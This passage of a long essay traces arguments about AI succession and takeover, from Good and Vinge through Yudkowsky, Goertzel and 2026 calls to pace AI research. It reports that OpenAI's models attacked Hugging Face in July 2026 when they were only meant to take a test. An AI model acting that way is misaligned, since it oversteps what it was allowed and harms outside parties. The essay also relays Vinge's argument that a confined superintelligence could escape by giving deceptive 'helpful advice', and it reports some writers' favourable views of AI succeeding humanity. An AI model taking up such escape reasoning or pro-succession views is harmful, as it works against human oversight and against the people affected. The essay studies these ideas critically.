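People who speak in favour of succession may make up to three claims: that it will happen, that it is not bad, and that people should help it along. None follows from the others. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton makes only the first. "My guess is that they will take over," he said in a lecture in Toronto (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*), but he was there partly to warn about the existential risks. Moravec and Sutton make all three claims. De Garis is harder to place, because he thought extermination would be terrible for humans but still leaned towards building the machines. Yudkowsky's early remarks on a "Shiva-Singularity" had a similar structure.

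Sutton offers the fullest argument for the forecast. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass either to AIs or to people enhanced by AI. His first step, that there is no world government, is weaker than it looks, because countries have still managed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to keep human cloning rare. Halting AI would be harder because the rewards are much greater, but the lack of a world government doesn't make it impossible. The fourth step, that the more intelligent gain power, is plausible when one group is vastly more intelligent than another,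 as humans are compared with other animals. It is much less reliable among people, since the cleverest are seldom the most powerful.

The claim that succession is inevitable also supports Sutton's argument less than he suggests. Everyone alive today will die, but that is no reason to hasten anyone's death. Even if succession is certain, people can still affect when it happens and what kind of successors they get. Delaying it by thirty years would allow most people now alive to live out much of their lives.

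He opposes central control. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his view that calls for such control come from fear, and that central authorities would abuse their power. He prefers cooperation between many independent people and machines. Such cooperation is attractive among parties of roughly equal strength who each have something to offer the others. It is hard to see why it would last once power had concentrated in the most intelligent, as he predicts in the fourth step of his argument.

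### Successors without feelings or human values

Suppose that machines replace humanity, settle the galaxy and make scientific discoveries that people never could, but none of them is conscious, so no one is there to enjoy the discoveries. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared this future to a Disneyland without children. Most people's approval of succession probably depends on an unstated assumption that the successors would have lives worth living.

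An accelerationist who judges progress by energy use has no obvious reason to object to a future of unconscious machines, which could capture sunlight as well as conscious ones. Verdon's circle answered that there was no need to worry, because "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. Nobody knows whether consciousness gives a machine any advantage, and a calculator does arithmetic well without it. The answer also suggests that accelerationists care about consciousness as well as energy, in which case energy use is the wrong measure of progress.

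Sutton's claim that AI is the universe's next big step applies whether or not the machines feel anything. But his comparison with slavery applies only if they can be wronged, and it is doubtful that anyone can wrong a machine with no experiences. Moravec could accept unconscious robots if all he wanted was for human knowledge to survive, but a parent who is proud of a child normally assumes that the child is conscious.

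Suppose instead that the successors are conscious and happy, but care about nothing that humans value. They have no friendship, art or curiosity, and they take intense pleasure in making paperclips. Moravec's argument fails here because he expected his robots to preserve the memory of humanity, and these successors would have no reason to. A Cosmist who admires intelligence for its own sake could still approve, and so could a strict utilitarian who thinks only the amount of happiness matters. For everyone else, the example shows that a successor can be more intelligent than humans and still not be worth having.

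Daniel Faggella, a writer and podcast host, accepts this and asks how people should define a "worthy successor". His interview with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, is part of a series on the question. Faggella's own conditions include consciousness, so he would reject the galaxy of zombies. He does not require human values to survive, and in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that the singularity will destroy almost any trace of them. His approach is more careful than simple enthusiasm for intelligence, but it would be very hard for developers to follow, because nobody has the reliable test for machine consciousness that they would need before handing over the future.

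### The objection from consent

People alive now have not agreed to be replaced, even by successors that were conscious, kind and wise. Replacement seems to require more than the majority agreement that Haggstrom wanted before any launch, because a majority has no right to vote for the death of a minority.

Members who accept being replaced could reply with Moravec's comparison to children, since every generation gives way to the next without being asked. But children don't normally kill their parents, and parents choose to have them. Most people have never heard of the idea that machines should succeed humans, so they can't have chosen it.

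Replacement might avoid the objection if people gradually had fewer children, left more of the world to machines, and died out without anyone being harmed, but this would take a long time. Even if nobody had another child, some people would still be alive a century from now. If each couple had one child, the population would halve with every generation and take about thirty generations, or more than 800 years, to fall from eight billion to a handful. Anyone who expects replacement within decades must therefore expect either that nearly everyone will choose to become a machine or that machines will kill people or let them die.

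### Positions on extinction

The table compares these views with Yudkowsky's earlier and later positions. None of its sources gives a percentage for human extinction. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports odds from Sutton, but they are for the arrival of something like AGI, which he put at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

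| Position | Likelihood of extinction or replacement | How bad it would be | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000–2001 | Likely from nanotechnology if nobody intervened; unknown from superintelligence | Very bad, but less pointless if a superior mind resulted | Build superintelligence quickly; no bans |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | The worst outcome | A worldwide halt |
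| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | A serious risk that people can probably manage | Very bad | Strong defences, open markets, narrow restrictions and merging |
| Altman, 2025–2026 | Not stated; expects a hugely positive result | Very bad | Solve alignment, then spread access widely |
| Wood, 2022 | Not stated; dreadful and wonderful results both possible | Catastrophic | Agree on principles and steer before AGI exists |
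| Moravec, 1988 | Expected, as humans fade away | Acceptable if the robots remember us | Build the robots; let people join them |
| De Garis, 2005 | A real danger, with a war that kills billions | Terrible for humans, but perhaps worth it | Build artilects, with misgivings |
| Sutton, 2023 onwards | Succession inevitable; extinction not stated | Succession is good | Embrace AI; resist central control |
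| Verdon's accelerationists, 2022 | Not stated | Acceptable if intelligence keeps growing | Go as fast as possible |

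## How the movement received the warnings of Good and Vinge

Good and Vinge gave the movement its central ideas, and both warned that machines more intelligent than people might be dangerous. Some members ignored these warnings, for instance by quoting an argument without its caveats. Others gave reasons for thinking the danger was small, and others accepted the warnings and made the danger a subject of research. Almost nobody read Good's gravest warning for many years, so the movement could not respond to it during that time.

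### Good's opening sentence and his proviso

Good opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Soon afterwards, he predicted an intelligence explosion and added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The opening sentence gives a reason to build the machine quickly, while the proviso sets a condition for the result to be good. If both are right, people are in danger if they don't build the machine or if they build one they can't control. The proviso also offers little practical help, because a machine that honestly explains how to control it is already cooperating, and one that isn't docile could give false advice.

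In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a 2013 extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, the film-maker James Barrat claimed that people who quote Good almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso. Some well-known texts suggest that he was half right. Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) both quote the famous paragraph with the proviso but without the opening sentence.

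Writers outside the movement vary more. The technology writer Nicholas Carr quoted both in *The last invention*, a post from around 2012 on the blog Rough Type. An online collection of quotations from Good includes the opening sentence but stops just before the proviso, without marking the cut. A course page from Roanoke College stops at the same place, even though it takes its quotations from Barrat's book.

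Five texts are too few to show how often writers leave out Good's warning or his reason for hurrying. But the two texts by the movement's leading writers kept the warning and left out the reason for hurrying, the opposite of what one would expect from people trying to hide the danger.

Barrat and Carr also disagree about how much the proviso meant to Good. Barrat thinks Good was acutely aware that the machine could turn on its makers. Carr calls the proviso a quick aside and thinks Good considered a bad outcome unlikely. Barrat quotes Good's 1962 prediction that such machines would have to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for problems "created by their own existence". Good's examples were overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment caused by simpler robots. These are problems for a government to manage, however, and much milder than a machine that refuses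 to obey.

### "Survival" and "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote playfully in the third person. According to Barrat, he repeated the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" His reason was that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

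Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat thinks probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy when he visited her in Blacksburg, Virginia, after Good died in 2009.

This evidence is thin, since it consists of a few sentences Barrat quotes from one document and Pendleton's memory that Good had changed his mind. The tone is another reason for care, because Good enjoyed ideas he only half believed. For example, he used to say that God sends more coincidences to people who doubt Her. He wrote only that he "suspects" extinction and gave no probability, although another friend says he once put the probability that God exists at 0.1.

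Still, the passage is good evidence that Good had lost confidence in his opening sentence. Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but the biography shows a change only in what he thought would follow from it. He feared that machines would take over, so he almost certainly still believed that they would become more capable than people. The passage doesn't show that he had worked out a detailed argument for extinction, so people who cite it as the considered verdict of the idea's inventor are reading too much into it.

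The movement could have heard from Good himself in 1998, when Hanson invited him and 33 others to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen people sent comments, but Good did not (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). It would be unfair to accuse members of ignoring Good's change of mind before 2013. After that it was easy to find, and the Roanoke course page includes it.

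### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge published his warning where everyone could see it. The subtitle of his essay is *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and on the first page he predicts that the human era will end shortly after people create superhuman intelligence. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
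- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge expected rapid change because he thought progress depends on how fast something can test ideas. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which tests changes on living animals. People can imagine what would happen and reject most bad ideas without acting on them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A superhuman mind would run these mental tests even faster.

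He then asked how bad the result could be, and answered "pretty bad". He named physical extinction as one possibility but thought there might be worse ones. Minds of about human ability would still be useful in a post-human world, as components of larger systems. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that today we would put them in a mental hospital. These beings might be the closest thing left to humanity. This fear, of minds that go on living under terrible conditions, differs from the one that dominates the movement today.

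Vinge did not think safety measures would hold. Eric Drexler, the main early theorist of nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. In ten years, the masters would do little more than five minutes' worth of thinking at the prisoner's speed. If Vinge is right, relying on Good's proviso is dangerous, because the machine's advice on how to control it could help it escape.

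Drexler's other suggestion was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. For example, a trading program that asks permission before every deal would lose money to one that doesn't.

Competition was also why he thought nobody could prevent the Singularity. He wrote that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first.

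This argument works well against a ban in one country, but Vinge applied it too broadly. A government that believed a machine would kill its own citizens would gain nothing by building it first. The race continues only if at least one competitor doubts the danger or expects to control the machine. That is quite likely, but governments can change their beliefs.

Vinge thought people might still have some influence, like someone who sets off an avalanche and can't stop it but may be able to affect where it goes. He also recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule," which he attributed to Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior being gains by following it.

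### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people more intelligent, would be a safer path. He thought it would probably be much easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, designing better software for group work, and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He also suggested linking computers directly to the brain, and wrote that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus.

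By the end of this discussion, Vinge was no longer sure that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building AI. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite". Human beings evolved to compete, sometimes to the death, and a more intelligent human would still have those instincts. Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He still wanted people to pursue amplification because it might give them more options, but he did not want to cut funding for AI.

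In Vinge's best case, people would become their own successors and could live for as long as the universe allowed. But he thought a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it started as. He said this future looked like humanity's happiest dreams from one angle, and much like his worst case from another.

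### Vinge's later views

Vinge became more explicit about the dangers in 1998, in his reply to the comments Hanson had collected. He wrote that a Singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". He expected a very fast takeoff but hoped for a slow one, which he said would be "ever so much safer". He worried most about a hard takeoff during an arms race. He imagined two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good. As they spied on each other, the race would speed up until they were taking huge risks in its final hours, and he wrote that the result "might be a real extinction event".

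He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. In this scenario, analysts in 2050 explain that it was never possible because of a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware doubled what software could do, the next doubling would require a millionfold improvement. Every attempt to build a very large system would fail. Vinge stressed that he was not claiming this rule was true and that he had not defined "effectiveness".

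Vinge's scenario was useful because he said what evidence would count for or against it. If people went on designing large systems by traditional, fully predictable methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, a Singularity was probably coming. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train instead of writing their rules, so by Vinge's test the evidence now favours the Singularity. However, he called the test speculation, and a method can resemble biology without leading to superhuman minds.

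### Answers in the 1998 discussion

Several commentators on Vinge gave reasons to be less afraid. Max More doubted that human-level machines would quickly lead to superhuman ones. He also thought that a superintelligence would have to work with slower people, companies and machines, so the world would change over years rather than overnight. That would give people more time to correct mistakes.

Michael Nielsen, who published his own warning about superintelligence in 2025, suggested in 1998 that such machines might not care about the things people want to control. Humans and bacteria, for example, both have some claim to dominate the Earth, and they mostly live alongside each other. Vinge agreed that this was possible and wondered whether superintelligences might prefer to live on a neutron star, but he pointed out that less advanced superhumans might stay behind. The comparison with bacteria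 also offers little comfort, because people readily kill bacteria that get in their way.

Bostrom's answer mattered most later. He argued that a superintelligence would not rebel merely because it was intelligent, and would keep its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. He recognised that a machine could have the wrong goals, and could in principle want only to turn the universe into park benches, but he treated this as an unlikely accident because he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. Yudkowsky now thinks that developers using current methods are almost certain to make that mistake.

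In 1998, however, Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic than any of the others. He said in the discussion that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, and that if superintelligences exterminated people, they would do so for reasons the victims would accept if intelligent enough. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with him but urged caution. Yudkowsky had called the Singularity both good and inevitable, and Vinge warned that many successful ideologies had persuaded people with the same combination of claims, whether or not the claims were true. He added that such claims are sometimes correct, so people should watch what happens.

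Much of the discussion was about matters other than the warnings. Vinge reported that the most common criticism was of his claim that people could never understand superhuman minds. Hanson complained that this idea stopped people from thinking, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to end arguments. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about such minds, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if there was a soft takeoff.

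Hanson had wanted Vinge to defend precise claims about how soon and how fast the change would come. In the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, Hanson gave up, writing that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. His frustration is understandable, because Vinge preferred to compare scenarios and gave no probability for extinction. His readers could easily admire the warning without having to accept or refute it.

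### What the activists kept

Yudkowsky took Vinge's prediction much more seriously than Vinge's unease. During the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had "noticed" the Singularity, not invented it. Two years later, when someone on a mailing list suggested calling the movement's members "Vernans", Yudkowsky objected that nobody cared what he or Vinge thought unless one of them happened to be right.

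Yudkowsky made the same point formally in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which says that neither he, nor Vinge, nor the Singularity Institute had any authority over other Singularitarians beyond what those Singularitarians chose to grant. This was a healthy rule, because people should judge a warning by its reasons rather than by who gives it. It also meant that activists could adopt Vinge's idea without having to share his fears.

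In the same document, Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* and called it the "final heart" of the Singularity. Vinge had written that when people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will "pass beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky had first read the word "Singularity" in this passage. He reasoned that people in every earlier age had been wrong about important questions, so people today probably were too, and a greater intelligence would be better able to find the right answers.

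Vinge was much less comfortable with the same idea. In 1993 he wrote that he would rather be looking at these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Yudkowsky's conclusion also doesn't follow from the passage, because if people can't understand what a superintelligence will do, they can't know that it will do good. Bostrom had similarly argued in 1998 that if the future after the Singularity were completely unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to try to steer it, since they couldn't tell what effect their actions would have.

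The activists agreed with Vinge that bans would fail, but they cared less about the slow takeoff he hoped for. In the posts from 1998, Yudkowsky estimated that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first machine with superhuman scientific ability, and he did not present this as a danger. He also wanted to build an AI as soon as possible, while Vinge wanted people to give more attention to amplification.

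### From warning to research

Yudkowsky began working on safety in 2000, within two years of Vinge's advice to him. He traced this to a flaw in his own theory, so Vinge should not get the credit. But his work on Friendly AI started from Vinge's 1993 conclusion that people could rely on neither confinement nor strict rules.

The institute's later researchers treated both Good and Vinge as part of their field. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited Vinge's 1993 essay and four of Good's papers, published between 1959 and 1982. In 2013 More and Natasha Vita-More, another leading transhumanist, included Vinge's essay in *The Transhumanist Reader*, a collection of the movement's classic texts.

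Universities also took up the subject. Carr wrote his post when Cambridge was setting up its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Two of the centre's founders, the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, had compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are dying out mostly because humans control their environment, not because humans hate them. Carr doubted that research would help, since gorillas have failed to influence a more intelligent species. But people, unlike gorillas, would at least choose how to build the more intelligent machines. Vinge had relied on this advantage when he wrote that "we are the initiators".

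Research on Friendly AI deals with only part of what Good and Vinge feared. Both thought competition would stop people from holding back, and a better understanding of machines' goals does not remove that pressure.

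## How the movement and the AI companies received Yudkowsky's warnings

Good and Vinge ran no organisation, so people could take up their ideas without having to argue with them. Yudkowsky was much harder to avoid, because he had co-founded an institute and his writing in favour of superintelligence had first interested many people in it. When he decided that it would probably kill everyone, some of those people argued with him, and others went on to found or fund AI companies. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were also calling for slower progress, though mostly for different reasons.

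### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who was trying to build AGI, gave the most detailed early reply from inside the movement. He had spoken at the Singularity Summits and held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first money for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. The institute later decided OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

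In 2010 readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments on Goertzel's blog, and several hoped that OpenCog would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure that an AGI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel (2010) replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the belief behind these comments, that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. The transhumanist think tank IEET also published the post.

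Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he saw no good reason to think this likely. He complained that nobody had set out a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he reconstructed one himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with values roughly like ours might soon lose all respect for them.
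3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI is intelligent enough, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from an AGI without a proof of friendliness would very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise "reasonably plausible". He wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. Yudkowsky had believed something similar as a teenager.

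Against the second premise, he argued that human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust. This reply is weak because history shows only that human values can survive changes made by humans, who have similar brains and depend on one another. It doesn't show what would happen if a powerful machine copied most of our values but missed one, such as the importance of letting people choose how to live.

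He had a stronger case on the third. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He has been right about gradual progress so far, since AI systems have taken years to advance from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours. But this progress doesn't show how fast a takeoff would be once it started.

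Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was to be true, and expected experiments with early AGI systems to give him one. He doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists might later revise, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system would be partly unpredictable if it had to run on a realistic amount of computing power. His own GOLEM design might be a route to provable safety, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

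These were good reasons to doubt that the institute's research would succeed, but they don't show that an AGI without a proof would be safe. If Yudkowsky's four premises are true and a proof is impossible, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build AGI, which is roughly the position he later reached.

Goertzel wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. One reader found this puzzling, because Goertzel had elsewhere called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. The reader's puzzlement was reasonable, because a danger can be worth avoiding even if it is unlikely. A 5% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 400 million deaths on average, about as many as occur in six or seven years at the current rate of about 62 million a year.

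Goertzel considered the harm that delay could do. He joked that people who avoided building a beneficial AGI were "killing my grandma", and suspected that humanity needed AGI to protect it from other dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2000 and then given it up.

Goertzel also named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as well-informed people who rejected the Scary Idea, and readers on LessWrong asked for evidence that Bostrom did. Five years later, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued that advanced AI could be a major existential risk. He added that Bostrom wanted heavy regulation, and perhaps to restrict work on advanced AI to a few government-approved researchers. Bostrom had still not said that disaster was highly likely, so Goertzel may have been right to list him, but on policy Bostrom was much closer to the institute than to Goertzel.

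Goertzel planned to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. People who accepted the Scary Idea thought this was the wrong order, because one of the early systems might start rapidly improving itself before humanity had decided.

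By Goertzel's account, the institute's researchers did no practical AGI work because of the Scary Idea. He carried on with OpenCog despite the warning. The two sides stayed on good terms. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, began a published exchange with Goertzel by listing what they agreed on, including that people could avoid involuntary death with the right technology (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*).

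### The separation from the optimists

The institute gave up the Summit and its old name in 2012 and 2013, which also separated Yudkowsky's warnings from the wider movement. People attracted by the future Kurzweil predicted now had fewer chances to hear from those who feared it, though the separation was not a judgment on Yudkowsky's argument.

The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. He recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

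The accelerationists who appeared in 2022 were more hostile. They call people who share Yudkowsky's fears "doomers", which makes the fear sound like a matter of temperament. By October 2026 the attacks had become more personal. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that opponents of AI safety were mainly attacking the people associated with it, especially effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Mowshowitz supports AI safety himself, so he is not a neutral judge.

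Some critics of doomers offer an argument. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who used to identify as an accelerationist, debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in November 2026. Shapira reports in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year and sees a 5% chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by 2050, but puts the chance of doom by then at "literally zero". Narayanan argues that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single AI could take control of the future.

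This resembles Hanson's old objection and is a reasonable argument against one AI taking over the world. It can't justify a probability of zero, because competing companies could all build AIs with the wrong goals. Narayanan himself said in the debate that all biological creatures might die. He also claimed that all economists agreed with him, but Shapira had already debated one, Noah Smith, who put the risk at 0.1%.

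### Thiel, DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg knew Yudkowsky's warnings before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In 2008 he had told Yudkowsky that a group that insisted on solving safety first would lose the race.

The Singularity Summit helped the new company, DeepMind, find money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, supported both the Summit and Yudkowsky's institute, and Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Summit in 2010. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an extract from her book *The Optimist*, describes Yudkowsky as a major influence on Thiel's early investments in AI. By her account, Yudkowsky also inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped introduce the company to Thiel, whose venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in it.

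Hagey also connects these events to OpenAI. Thiel and Altman talked about DeepMind's progress before Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015. Thiel's complaints that technology was stagnating had also encouraged Altman to back more ambitious technology, including AI, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. According to Jeong's *"만들어지면 인류 절멸할 것"…초지능 AI의 섬뜩한 경고*, a report for the Korean broadcaster SBS, Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and influenced the founding of OpenAI.

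### Whether the warnings helped to start the race

If Altman is right, Yudkowsky helped to start the race that he now wants to stop, but that doesn't mean his warnings did. Until late 2002 he was urging people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and anyone who took up AI because of that work was responding to a promise rather than a warning. His later help in putting DeepMind in touch with Thiel, an investor, wasn't a warning either. Nor was the institute's funding of OpenCog, which paid for work on AGI six years after Yudkowsky had decided that he should not go ahead without knowing it was safe.

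A warning can still speed up a technology by convincing people that it is possible and powerful. Someone who believes that a superintelligence is coming, and that a careless developer would destroy the world, has a reason to build it first or to influence those who do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reasons partly in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic's founders wanted to show that careful development was possible and so put pressure on competitors to match it. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but he accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His account is evidence that fear of AI can speed up its development, but not that Yudkowsky's warnings did, because Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016 and gives his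 own reasons for doing so.

There are several reasons to doubt that Yudkowsky made a large difference. Shortform's (2026) summary of a podcast with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby reports that Luke Nosek of Founders Fund championed the investment in DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged such bets by giving his partners a free hand. An introduction from Yudkowsky would have achieved nothing if Nosek had not wanted to invest. Academic researchers with no connection to the movement also produced much of the progress in neural networks that made AI commercially attractive.

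If DeepMind would have found its first investors a year later without Yudkowsky, its own research might have been a year behind, but other laboratories would have continued as before, so AI as a whole would have been delayed by less than a year. The effect could have been larger if DeepMind's early success brought Google and OpenAI into the race. Altman also benefits from the story, because it makes his industry's best-known critic partly responsible for the industry.

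Yudkowsky's enthusiasm and contacts probably brought some people and money into AI sooner, when few investors took AGI seriously. The evidence that his warnings also did this is much weaker. Legg's case even counts against the idea that they did, since he rejected Yudkowsky's advice about safety for reasons of his own.

### The response to the book and the call for a ban

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought Yudkowsky's case to a much larger public in September 2025. *The New York Times* published a profile of him by Kevin Roose, headlined *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*.

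*Consciousness Still Matters*, a critical essay published in The Hinternet in November 2026, makes a comparison of this kind and also raises a real objection. The essayist calls Yudkowsky and Soares "enthusiasts" in Kant's sense, meaning people who work themselves into a tumult, as Kant thought the spirit-seer Swedenborg did. He also holds it against them that they come from the community that produced Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, which is guilt by association. His better point is that much of their book makes sense only if AI becomes conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary", but he thinks the answer affects what people should expect an AI to do.

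The example of Stockfish supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than their critic, because anyone can predict that it will punish a blunder without knowing whether it is conscious. But Stockfish never tries to stop its opponent from unplugging the computer. Their argument needs an example of a system that pursues its goal outside the task it was given. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face although they were only supposed to take a test, and people could see that the models were dangerous without settling whether they were conscious.

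In October 2025, a month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the first to sign.

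This was close to Yudkowsky's demand, but signatories did not have to accept his argument. The institute listed concerns ranging from people losing their economic value and freedoms to extinction, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign because of the other concerns. The statement showed that many prominent people were willing to call publicly for a ban, but the leading AI companies carried on with their work.

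### The employees' letter of July 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the next major statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

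They argued that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They also said that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on. Their argument combines Good's intelligence explosion with Vinge's point about competition. The statement doesn't cite Yudkowsky or mention extinction.

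Some signatories went much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared the moment when AI begins to improve itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had in 2007. Gao thought people had to coordinate to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google, by contrast, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

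The thousand people who signed the letter therefore did not necessarily share Yudkowsky's view. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it was clever to leave the existential threats unstated and ask only for preparations, because people could then sign without agreeing on the size of the risk or on whether to slow down yet. He would have preferred a more explicit letter, but it would probably have had fewer signatures.

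The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing AI development, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said that people might need to pace development to give society "enough time" to protect itself against the new capabilities. He connected this to the attack, which suggests that the attack affected him more than any argument Yudkowsky had made in more than twenty years of warning about AI.

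### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei had little patience with doomers. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that neither accelerationists nor advocates of AI safety had given people an inspiring future to fight for. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he thought "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". But he also thought the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

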